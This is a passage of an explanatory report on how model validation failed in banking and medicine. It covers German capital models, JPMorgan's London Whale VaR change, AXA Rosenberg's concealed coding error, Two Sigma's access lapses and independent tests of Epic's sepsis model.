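| Average predicted default rate | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 1.9% to 2.6% | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| Average risk weight | 61.6% | 49.0% |
| Average interest rate | 7.7% | 8.9% |

Banks predicted fewer defaults in the approved portfolios, but those loans defaulted more often in every year. Overall, the approved models underpredicted defaults by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), a later version of the paper, calculates that banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%, if the rules had used actual default rates. The 76% is not comparable with the ECB's 12%, because it covers only German corporate loans and comes from replacing one estimate,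 the predicted default rate, with the actual rate. The ECB's figure covers several kinds of model and records what supervisors imposed.

Because approved portfolios might have held different borrowers, the researchers looked at firms that borrowed from two of the 45 banks at once, where one bank had already moved the loan to an approved portfolio and the other had not. Both banks were estimating the chance that the firm would default within a year, which does not depend on the terms of either loan. In the 2021 version, estimates in approved portfolios were 22% to 29% lower for the same firm in the same year. If the bank that had not moved its loan put the chance of default at 1%, the other would typically put it at about 0.75%. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for each bank's general tendency to give high or low estimates in a given year.

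### Could the banks' validators have seen the gap?

The underprediction appeared in every year from 2008 to 2012, so annual validation did not remove it. But a gap that is obvious in pooled data can be hard to see in one bank's data. In 2008 the 45 banks had 51,332 lending relationships in approved portfolios, an average of about 1,140 each. The data cover only loans of at least €1.5 million.

A bank with 1,000 such loans and a predicted default rate of 1.8% should expect 18 defaults, with a standard deviation of about four if defaults are independent. If the true rate is 2.6%, it will see about 26, just under two standard deviations above the prediction. A validator might reasonably blame a bad year for the excess, especially in 2009. If the bank divides the loans among several models, each back-test includes even fewer defaults.

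After five years the same bank would have seen about 130 defaults against 90 expected, which is much harder to dismiss. A validator who checks only whether each year's result, on its own, is within the normal range could pass the model five times. A supervisor with data from all 45 banks could see the pattern in the first year. The German result therefore reflects how little a single bank's yearly test can detect as much as how well its validators did their work.

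### How far incentives explain the errors

A lower default estimate reduced the capital a bank had to hold, which gave it a motive to understate risk. Behn and colleagues tested this by checking whether the errors were larger where the capital saving was larger. Under the capital formula, required capital rises faster with the default estimate for safe borrowers than for risky ones. On the 2015 version's figures, cutting an estimate from 1% to 0.5% saves nearly four times as much capital as cutting one from 3% to 2.5%. The underestimation was indeed greatest for firms with low estimates. It was also greater at banks that were short of capital or had a large part of their balance sheet in loans.

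Interest rates give some indication that banks knew their models understated default risk. In the 2015 version, borrowers in approved portfolios paid about 0.9 percentage points more in interest, although the models rated them as safer. This evidence is weaker than the default data because the researchers had to infer interest rates by matching loan records with firms' accounts, which they could do for only a small subset of loans. A bank may also charge more because it has little competition or expects to recover less after a default, and neither reason implies that it disbelieved its own default estimate.

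Another possible explanation for the gap between the two groups is that, to impress supervisors, banks exaggerated risk in models still awaiting approval. Those models' estimates were slightly too high after 2008, so this may account for part of the gap, but it cannot explain why the approved models underestimated defaults.

Approval might also have stopped banks from adapting their models to the crisis. But the mismatch between risk weights and losses was worse under an advanced version of the system, which gave banks more freedom by letting them estimate loss given default as well. This comparison is not decisive, because banks chose which version to use, and those that chose the advanced one may have differed in other ways.

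When a bank moved an existing loan into an approved portfolio, the loan's default estimate did not change significantly. The larger errors were in new loans. The models underpredicted 2009 defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it, and 2010 defaults by about one point more.

This makes it unlikely that staff lowered the estimates once they affected capital requirements. A less deliberate process would fit the timing better. Any model rates some firms as safer than they are. Once a low estimate reduces the capital a bank must hold, the bank has a reason to lend more to firms with low estimates, including those whose risk the model understates. Loans chosen this way will default more often than predicted even if nobody alters the model. The banks that adopted the new system expanded their lending by about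 9% relative to other banks, and the growth was strongest among firms with low estimates, where the underprediction was also worst.

The evidence supports the claim that errors grew where they saved the banks money. It gives much less support to the claim that employees knowingly entered false estimates, and Behn and colleagues accept that their findings could be read in other ways. The distinction matters to validators because a model can pass every test on historical loans and then fail on the new loans that the bank makes because of the model. Approval before use cannot detect that failure, but a back-test that separates old loans from new ones could.

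The motive is also specific to capital models. If the personal-loan scorecard from the earlier example underpredicted defaults, the bank would lose money on its loans, so its owners would want accurate estimates, though a sales manager paid by loan volume might not. The German errors are therefore most informative about cases where the people responsible for a model gain from one kind of mistake.

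Economists disagree about the remedy. In a theoretical paper for the ECB, Colliard argues that floors on risk weights and limits based on total assets can backfire. Banks constrained by these rules lend less, which raises interest rates and gives other banks more reason to adopt optimistic models. He favours penalties for banks with low risk weights. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, prefer simpler rules, such as a leverage ratio, which sets capital against total assets regardless of their estimated risk. They also conclude that banks have less discretion when they are more distant from their supervisors. A leverage ratio would weaken the motive to understate risk but would not make a default model more accurate.

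### Different estimates for the same loan

American banks often share large corporate loans, with each lender holding a part. Each bank estimates the borrower's risk separately, so researchers can compare the estimates directly. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk than other banks did on the same loans.

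This might only mean that some banks are both optimistic and thinly capitalised. The researchers therefore also compared each bank with itself at different levels of capital, so that a constant difference, such as estimates always 20% below its partners', would not affect the result. A bank's estimates were further below its partners' when its capital was lower. The effect was stronger for loans that were large, risky or hard for outsiders to assess.

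In an earlier staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, Plosser and Santos found that average default estimates for a portfolio could differ by as much as one percentage point, which could improve a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by up to a third. These figures are upper limits and do not describe the average bank.

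When two banks' estimates for the same borrower differ, at least one must be wrong, but the difference does not show which. Loan prices suggest that thinly capitalised banks had the worse estimates. Their estimates explained the interest rates on their loans less well, so they seem to have contained less information.

*Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, uses confidential supervisory data on banks that reported default estimates for the same borrower and loan. It links disagreement between these estimates to differences between credit models and to private information about the borrower, as well as to incentives. Borrowers also paid more on loans with high disagreement, even after adjustment for measured risk. A low estimate from one bank is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the bank has understated the risk.

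A bank's own validators usually cannot make this comparison because they do not see other lenders' estimates. They can build a second model as a benchmark, but it will probably rely on much of the same data. A supervisor who collects estimates from every lender can compare them with little effort and without waiting for defaults.

### Trading models and the limits of back-testing

For trading, banks use value-at-risk models, which estimate the loss that a portfolio should only rarely exceed. With a 99% model, losses should exceed the estimate on one trading day in a hundred. Feedback is much faster than with loans because each day brings a new result. JPMorgan got a model of this type wrong before its 2012 trading loss.

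Even so, a year of daily results gives only a moderately reliable test. An accurate model should produce about 2.5 violations in 250 trading days. Under the international rules that followed the 1990s reforms, a bank's capital requirement goes up if it has five or more. By the binomial formula, assuming independent days, an accurate model has an 11% chance of reaching five, while a model that produces violations twice as often as it should has a 56% chance.

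Banks can learn more by testing parts of the portfolio separately, because errors in different trading desks may cancel out in the total. The ECB found that five of 31 banks tested only the total. It also set each bank's capital multiplier, which is applied to the model's estimate, according to the number and severity of the inspectors' findings the bank had not yet fixed. On average, the ECB added 0.63 to the standard multiplier of 3. About half of the banks ended up with a higher multiplier than before, and the rest with the same or a lower one.

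Researchers can also look for understated risk by counting violations, the days when a bank's trading losses exceed its model's estimate. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), by Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng, found that banks had more violations in the quarter after their equity capital fell. The pattern was stronger at banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under stress. Because actual losses show which estimates were too low, this method avoids the main weakness of comparing banks' estimates for shared loans. But capital tends to fall when markets turn volatile, and a model based on calmer months will then produce more violations even if nobody has manipulated it. To separate the two explanations, the paper also uses a jump in the rules' penalty scale, which changes what a bank gains from underreporting without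 changing market conditions.

### Do stronger risk functions go with lower risk?

None of these studies compares banks with good and bad validators. The closest evidence comes from *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), in which Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of the strength and independence of each company's risk management, using measures such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how much experience the board's risk committee had.

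Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year also went with lower exposure to extreme losses in the next. The pay comparison roughly measures standing, one requirement of effective challenge, so the result fits the view that a bank's risk staff need enough influence to stop a profitable mistake.

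The study cannot show that the risk officers caused the difference. A cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, in which case its bank would have done well in the crisis without the officer. Using the previous year's score rules out that this year's losses led the bank to strengthen its risk function, but it does not rule out that a lasting culture of caution affected both the score and the losses. The index also covers risk management as a whole, and a chief risk officer can reduce losses by setting lower limits on lending or trading without anyone finding an error in a model.

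## Investigations of firms whose model checks failed

Inspection findings and loan data can show that an error passed validation, but rarely how. Investigators of a large loss can read emails, listen to recorded calls and question the people involved. American authorities have published the results of such investigations into JPMorgan Chase's trading loss of 2012, a coding error at the fund manager AXA Rosenberg, and weak control over trading models at the hedge fund firm Two Sigma.

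### JPMorgan's new risk model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) managed about $350 billion of deposits that the bank did not need for lending. Its London traders also dealt in credit derivatives, which work much like insurance against companies defaulting. In 2012 these "London Whale" trades lost at least $6.2 billion. The fullest account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The subcommittee's staff collected nearly 90,000 documents and quoted at length from a report by the bank's task force.

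One of the bank's daily risk figures was value-at-risk (VaR), here the loss a portfolio should exceed on only about one trading day in twenty. To calculate it, the bank worked out what its current positions would have gained or lost on each of the previous 264 trading days, and averaged the worst 33 results. If daily results follow a bell curve, that average is almost exactly the loss exceeded on one day in twenty.

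The bank limited the CIO's VaR to $95 million and its own total VaR to $125 million. On 16 January 2012, new credit positions pushed both figures over their limits, and the bank's total stayed above its limit for four days. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, then approved a temporary limit of $140 million for the bank. According to the email requesting their approval, a new model would soon cut the CIO's figure by 44%.

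The new model came from the business whose risk it measured. Its designer, Patrick Hagan, was a mathematician who worked with the CIO's traders and had never designed a VaR model before. He reported to Javier Martin-Artajo, who ran the credit trading. Researchers had to infer a motive from the pattern of errors in the German loan data, but here an email documents it. In December 2011 Martin-Artajo proposed cutting the CIO's risk-weighted assets by $13 billion, including $7 billion through model changes. After the limit breach, he told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation".

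### What the reviewers saw and approved

The bank's Model Review Group, a team of validators in the risk division, was supposed to catch errors before the model went into use, and it noticed several. The calculation ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand, which the reviewers called "error prone". They also found mathematical problems and asked the developers for plans to fix everything. Nobody set deadlines for this work, and the CIO never finished it.

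The reviewers did only limited back-testing, because the CIO lacked the data for more. JPMorgan normally ran a new model beside the old one for several months, but according to the task force the reviewers did not compare the two models' results. They approved the new model on 30 January. For 27 January, the first day it covered, the new model put the CIO's VaR at $66 million, while the old model put it at $132 million. Such different figures for the same positions should have stopped the approval until someone could explain them. Hagan couldn't have explained them. He told investigators that he had never fully understood the old model, and he had written that his method would tend to give higher figures.

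He then ran the model himself, and on some days spent hours typing trading data into spreadsheets. The task force found frequent changes to formulas and code, a component the reviewers had never approved, and calculation errors that probably halved the measured volatility in part of the model. VaR rises roughly in line with volatility, so these errors could account for much of the gap between the two models.

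JPMorgan kept the value-at-risk (VaR) limit for its Chief Investment Office at $95 million, despite a recommendation to lower it to $70 million to match the new model. Traders who had been $37 million over the limit on the old model were now $29 million under it. Between the end of 2011 and the end of March 2012, the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in face value. On 6 April the new model gave a VaR of $68 million, while the old one would have given $192 million. The OCC, the bank's supervisor, had received copies of emails about the change but asked no questions at the time. JPMorgan went back to the old model in May, after about three and a half months.

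The subcommittee concluded that the portfolio could not have tripled without the new model, but an accurate VaR might only have delayed the trades. The subcommittee's conclusion assumes that the bank would have enforced the old limit, and in January the bank had raised the limit instead. The portfolio also exceeded a limit on its sensitivity to credit prices, by 100% in January and by 270% in early February, and CIO staff responded by criticising the measure.

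Back-testing after launch would also have compared VaR with reported daily losses that were too small, because the traders were overvaluing their positions. The bank later added $660 million to its losses for the first quarter.

### How the bank's account differs

JPMorgan told investigators that it had spent more than a year planning and developing the model, that it wanted to comply early with new international capital rules, and that the old model overstated risk. Hagan had some evidence of the overstatement. Over the previous year, the bank's losses had never exceeded its daily VaR, though an accurate model should have produced 12 or 13 days when they did. If the model were accurate and days were independent, the chance of no such days in 250 would be about three in a million. But these results covered the whole bank, so they don't establish that the old model was too cautious about one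 fast-growing portfolio in London.

The bank also denied that it had changed the model to give traders more room. The subcommittee thought the emails clearly showed traders pressing for quick approval so they could end the breach and take more risk. Both accounts may be partly right, since people who sincerely think a model overstates their risk will also welcome a lower figure. The task force itself accepted that there was some evidence that the reviewers had hurried under pressure and may therefore have been more willing to overlook flaws.

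The task force was not independent. A senior JPMorgan executive led it, and Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, objected that its views on Dimon's role matched the conclusions Dimon had already reached. This is a reason to distrust the passages that clear the bank's leaders, but it matters less for admissions of fault, which the bank had begun to make earlier. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), for example, called the CIO's judgement and execution "poor".

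### The warning that risk staff dismissed

The growing risk had shown up in a different model, the comprehensive risk measure (CRM). The CRM estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a year of severe market stress, and JPMorgan calculated it with 99% confidence. The CIO's figure rose from just under $2 billion on 4 January to $3.2 billion two weeks later. Technical problems then halted the calculations for five weeks. The next figure, for positions held on 22 February, was $6.3 billion, and it reached the CIO in early March.

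Peter Weiland, the CIO's chief market risk officer, wrote that the numbers looked "like garbage", and later said he meant they were unreliable. In effect he overrode the model because its output clashed with the CIO's own analysis. C.S. Venkatakrishnan, the head of the bank's model-risk group, replied on 7 March that the model had not changed and that $33 billion of new positions explained the increase. Martin-Artajo disputed this. The traders made very large trades in the second half of March before Venkatakrishnan convinced Ina Drew, who headed the CIO, and she stopped the trading on 23 March.

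The CRM figure is close to the eventual loss, and Weiland later testified that it had proved accurate. Some of that closeness must be luck, because the CRM estimates an extreme loss rather than a likely one, and this figure left out everything the traders bought after 22 February. Venkatakrishnan's ability to trace the increase to particular trades is better evidence that the warning was sound.

The review group's weakness extended well beyond one model. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the subcommittee, summarised the OCC's later findings in *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules*, a letter to bank supervisors from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. JPMorgan was using 40 VaR models that its own validators had disapproved, though disapproval alone does not prove that a model's figures are wrong. The CIO had used another for several years without approval because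 its developers never supplied the documents the reviewers requested, and the reviewers did not take the matter to senior management. The OCC thought the group lacked stature within the bank.

### AXA Rosenberg's hidden coding error

AXA Rosenberg let a model choose its clients' investments with very little human involvement. One part rated companies on their earnings and valuation, another estimated risks, and a third, the optimiser, balanced the two and recommended a portfolio. In April 2007 the firm's research centre installed a new version of the risk part, and two programmers made a mistake in the code that linked it to the optimiser. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms, reconstructed what followed in *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011).

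Some risk figures reached the optimiser as percentages and others as decimals, and the code did not convert the decimals, so a 4% risk that arrived as 0.04 counted for a hundredth of what it should have. The mistake affected risks that many shares have in common, such as those of their industry or country, so the optimiser could concentrate a portfolio in one industry with almost no penalty.

Nobody independent checked the programmers' work, and the research centre's simulations before launch did not reveal the mistake. The firm told clients that its internal controls covered the centre, but it had not applied some of them there, including internal audit. Only a small group around the co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, had full access to the code. A validator with access could have entered the same risk as a decimal and then as a percentage, and compared the resulting portfolios.

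Clients complained about poor returns and too much exposure to particular industries before anyone at the firm found the cause. In June 2009, 26 months after launch, an employee discovered the error while comparing the next version of the risk model with the one in use, and wanted to fix it immediately. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), Rosenberg, the firm's chairman and owner of 21% of it, told staff to keep quiet about the error, to leave the repair until the next version was ready, and not to inform the chief investment officer. In October, Rosenberg told the board that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes in the model.

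The firm's rules required staff to tell its top managers about any control failure that lost more than a small sum. One senior executive argued for telling the chief executive, according to the SEC's *AXA Rosenberg*. But Rosenberg had invented the model, and most of the people who knew about the error worked under his guidance, so the rule did little to constrain him.

The concealed error came to light partly because a second team, a London group that reported to the chief investment officer, had been testing the model since early 2009 in response to clients' complaints. By August the group was close to finding the error, and in early September research-centre staff admitted it. The firm corrected the model for American portfolios that month and for the others by early November, though some members of the committee that authorised the change did not know they were correcting a mistake. The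 chief executive learned of the error in late November, and clients learned of it in April 2010, after the SEC had announced an examination. Finextra's *Axa Rosenberg discovers coding error in risk program* quotes a letter to clients in which the firm conceded that it had not reported the error in a "complete and timely manner".

The error affected 608 of 1,421 client portfolios and cost them an estimated $216.8 million, an average of about $357,000 each. The firm compensated the clients and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a ban from the industry. The firm and Rosenberg settled without admitting or denying the findings.

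The SEC did not divide the loss between the periods before and after discovery. The error lasted about 29 months in American portfolios, and staff knew of it for only the last three. The missing code check therefore probably cost clients more than the concealment did, although losses may not have built up evenly.

### Two Sigma's open access to its models

Two Sigma's weakness was in controlling who could alter a model once it was running. The SEC (2025) said employees had recognised vulnerabilities in some of the firm's investment models in or before March 2019. Carlton Fields' *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprints* explains that some staff had unrestricted access to a database behind the models. The Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Settles With Two Sigma for Supervisory Failures and Whistleblower Rule Violations* says employees had raised the problem internally, but the SEC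 alleged that the firm failed to act on their reports.

Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for January 2025* (2025) reports that the SEC found the firm's action inadequate from March 2019 to October 2023. The SEC also charged the firm with failing to supervise an employee who made unauthorised changes to an investment model. The weakness stayed open for about four and a half years, though the unauthorised changes may have affected trading for less of that time.

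Even a perfect validation cannot protect a firm from such a change. If validators test a model in March and a researcher alters one of its settings in June, the validation report is still correct about the model they tested, but the firm is now trading with a different one. A firm can prevent this by stopping the people who build models from changing the live versions, or by comparing the live code and settings with the approved copy every day. Both are simpler than testing a doubtful assumption, because nobody has to judge whether the model is good.

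Two Sigma repaid $165 million to affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the charges. The firm told InvestmentNews (*NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M*) that it had reported the issue itself in 2023 and promptly compensated clients. This is consistent with the SEC's complaint, which concerned earlier years. The SEC also objected that Two Sigma required departing employees to disclose whether they had made complaints. Such a requirement could discourage people who knew about a weakness from reporting it to a regulator.

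### Where the checks broke

The table below covers the three firms, and JPMorgan and Two Sigma each appear twice. The last column gives a control aimed at each kind of failure.

| Where the check broke | What happened | Control aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody found the error | AXA Rosenberg's unit mistake, April 2007 to June 2009 | An independent test of the code before launch |
| Staff found a weakness but the firm did not repair it | JPMorgan's manual spreadsheets; Two Sigma's open access | No approval, or only a temporary one, until the repair is complete |
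| A senior person hid the error | Rosenberg's order to keep quiet, June 2009 | A reporting line that bypasses the model's owner |
| The model changed after approval | Two Sigma's unauthorised changes; JPMorgan's formula changes | Restricted access and a daily comparison with the approved version |

More skilled validators would mainly help with the first kind of failure. JPMorgan's reviewers knew enough to see that the spreadsheets were unsafe, and the AXA Rosenberg employee understood the error precisely. But neither the reviewers nor the employee had the standing to get the model changed, which effective challenge requires. The employee also lacked the independence it requires, since he worked on a project that Rosenberg oversaw.

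The same records also show some checks that worked, though late, without a regulator's help. At AXA Rosenberg, benchmarking a new model against the old one exposed an error that simulations had missed. The London team, which reported outside Rosenberg's group and had a specific complaint to investigate, forced the admission that led to a repair.

JPMorgan's central modelling staff had a more mixed result, holding firm on the CRM model's formula but giving way on which positions it covered. When Hagan attacked the model in March 2012 and called part of its method "madness", they defended it, and he stopped pressing for a rewrite at that point. He proposed instead to divide the credit positions between two capital models in whatever way gave the bank the lowest total capital requirement. The bank let him divide the existing portfolio this way once and choose a model for each new trade, provided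 that no position moved afterwards.

### What evidence from failures leaves out

A model that validators reject before launch causes no loss, so investigators don't examine the decision to reject it. Suppose one bank builds 100 faulty models and its validators stop 95, while another builds ten and its validators stop five. Both banks end up with five faulty models in use and may have the same number of scandals, although the first bank's validators caught 95% of the faulty models and the second's caught 50%. Investigations can therefore show that a check can fail in a certain way, but not how often it does.

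These investigations also lack a comparison group. Banks that lost nothing may also have the manual spreadsheets, hurried approvals and weak reviewers that look like causes at a bank that lost $6.2 billion. JPMorgan offers a partial comparison, because it was using 40 other disapproved VaR models and Levin's letter mentions no comparable loss from any of them. Ignoring validators may do little visible harm in most cases and still be dangerous on average.

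Enforcement cases are also a selected sample. The SEC brings cases against firms that breach their duties, and a firm that knows about a fault and does nothing is an easier target than one that finds an honest mistake and promptly corrects it. Errors that nobody finds don't lead to cases. In all three cases here, someone inside the firm knew about a weakness before the firm repaired it, but because of this selection, that is only weak evidence that detection is rarely the problem.

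Firms' validation files would provide more complete evidence, because they record which models validators rejected or sent back, but firms have little reason to publish them.

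## Independent tests of prediction models used in hospitals

A hospital that buys a prediction model can test it on its own patients, and some hospitals publish the results. Hospitals also learn the outcomes much sooner than lenders learn of loan defaults, often within days. The best-documented case is a model that predicts sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment improves a patient's chances, but doctors find sepsis hard to recognise while it is developing.

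Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to more than half of American hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression, like the loan scorecard, and Epic developed it using data from about 405,000 patient visits and stays at three health systems. It gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. By 2021 hundreds of hospitals had the model, but nobody outside Epic and its partner health systems had published a test of it.

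### The test at Michigan Medicine

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system. They used Michigan's alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. The published totals give the following counts.

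| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

In medicine, sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, which differs from the *d′* of signal detection theory. The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, which was 843 of 6,971, or 12%. Clinicians would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. If 1% of patients had developed sepsis instead of 7%, the same model with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate would have had a positive predictive value of about 2%.

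Both measures change with the alert threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic's documents listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The AUC in the Michigan test was 0.63.

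Clinicians answering these alerts might have noticed that most were false, but they would have received no alert for the 1,709 cases the model missed. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and so cannot judge a model's accuracy across a population.

### Why Epic's figures were higher

Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way can score well by recognising patients clinicians already suspect of having sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use and excluded scores produced after a clinician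 had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined and timed sepsis differently. A validator who only recalculated Epic's AUC on Epic's data would therefore have confirmed it.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before launch. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company thought a higher threshold would suit ward doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also lower sensitivity below 33%. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUC of 0.63, because the AUC doesn't depend on it.

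Epic's better argument was that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The model flagged these patients, who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics within three hours of onset. They made up 7% of all sepsis cases and about 21% of those treated late, which is the more useful comparison. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the 1,709 sepsis patients the model did not flag received antibiotics in time, which leaves roughly 680 who did not. To help the 183, clinicians would have had to find them among 6,971 flagged hospitalisations, or one in 38.

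The company also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health, in South Carolina, that linked its system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Mortality is a more important measure than AUC, but other improvements in sepsis care at the same time could also explain the association.

### The revised model and its newest tests

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many small decision trees and can be trained on a hospital's own records. Epic replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection and signs of organ failure. Three independent tests appeared in 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers four health systems just after each started using the new version. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis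 Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test at Mass General Brigham, in which the model scored patients but clinicians did not see the scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint without peer review, analyses silent scores at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals.

| Test | Visits and stays | AUC per visit or stay | Positive predictive value | Version |
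|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26%, at 60% sensitivity | Tuned locally |
| Dutta and colleagues, Mass General Brigham | 198,494 | 0.89 | 11%, at 82% sensitivity | Trained locally |
| Tuttle and colleagues, Tufts Medicine | 31,951 | 0.86 | 14.5%, at 62% sensitivity | Epic's general version |

Epic's own figures for the second version, 0.83 to 0.86, are consistent with these results. But comparing 0.63 with 0.82 to 0.92 exaggerates the improvement, because the new tests include emergency patients who went home the same day, and a model can easily tell most of them from patients with sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients whom doctors admitted from the emergency department. The four-system test is a fairer comparison because it used both versions on the same patients. The original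 had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version did better at every site.

The four systems needed very different thresholds, from 14 to 37, to reach 60% sensitivity. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore have missed many more patients or received far more alerts than it expected. The 60% figure excludes people who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour for such patients. At Michigan, they made up 30% of sepsis cases, so the model flagged about 42% of all cases there.

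The result also depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.94 under the definition behind Medicare's quality reporting and 0.85 under a definition used for public-health surveillance. When they kept only scores from before a clinician first ordered a lactate test, a common early step when doctors suspect sepsis, the AUC under the Sepsis-3 definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Some of the model's apparent accuracy may still come from patients whom clinicians have already begun to investigate.

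Clinicians saw the model's alerts in the four-system test, which could also have biased the results. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Because those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, a false alert may then be counted as correct. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after launch, which makes a large bias of this kind less likely. A silent test, in which clinicians do not see the alerts, avoids this bias.

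Tuttle and colleagues objected to scoring the model once per stay. The usual method compares a sepsis patient's highest score before onset with the highest score from another patient's whole stay, although clinicians have to respond to alerts as they come. When the researchers tested whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each score, the average AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting the model for eight hours after each alert lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed correct later warnings.

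The AUC of 0.62 may not apply elsewhere. The other two tests, in which scores were also evaluated individually, found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 over similar periods, but they used locally trained models and different methods of averaging. The finding on false alerts has better support because the four-system test found that clinicians would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

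### Which hospitals test their models

Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models, according to *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025). Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning differences in performance between groups of patients. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) compares the 2023 and 2024 surveys.

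| Hospitals that use predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least a few for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested at least a few for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Monitored all or most models after launch | Not asked | 58% |
| Monitored at least a few after launch | Not asked | 79% |

Most of the growth came from hospitals that already tested some models and began testing more of them. In 2024 another 15% answered "don't know" to the question on accuracy, which leaves about 3% that said they had tested none. The survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT, so a "don't know" suggests that the hospital lacks the kind of inventory that bank supervisors expect.

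In 2024, 76% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals, down from 44% a year earlier. For bias, the figures were 62% and 31%. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that testing was also more common at hospitals that had built their own models and at those with higher profit margins. Hospitals with less money tend to buy models off the shelf, and the developers may have used data from very different patients. A local test is especially useful in those cases, but these hospitals are the least able to run one. Nong's team suggested that hospitals don't test because of cost and a lack of technical staff and financial incentives, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy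 and bias, study says*.

Hospitals reported these results themselves, and only about half responded. The survey question covers tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so one central test could count for every hospital in a chain, even if the model works badly at some of them. A hospital could also answer yes after anything from a brief check to a study like Michigan's, and the answers don't show whether the test found a fault.

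Meanwhile, hospitals have been adopting tools that are harder to score. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals in the 2025 survey used generative AI, more than twice the share a year earlier, while 69% used predictive models. Hospitals most often use generative AI to draft notes from recorded consultations, and a note has no single later outcome to compare it with.

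### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

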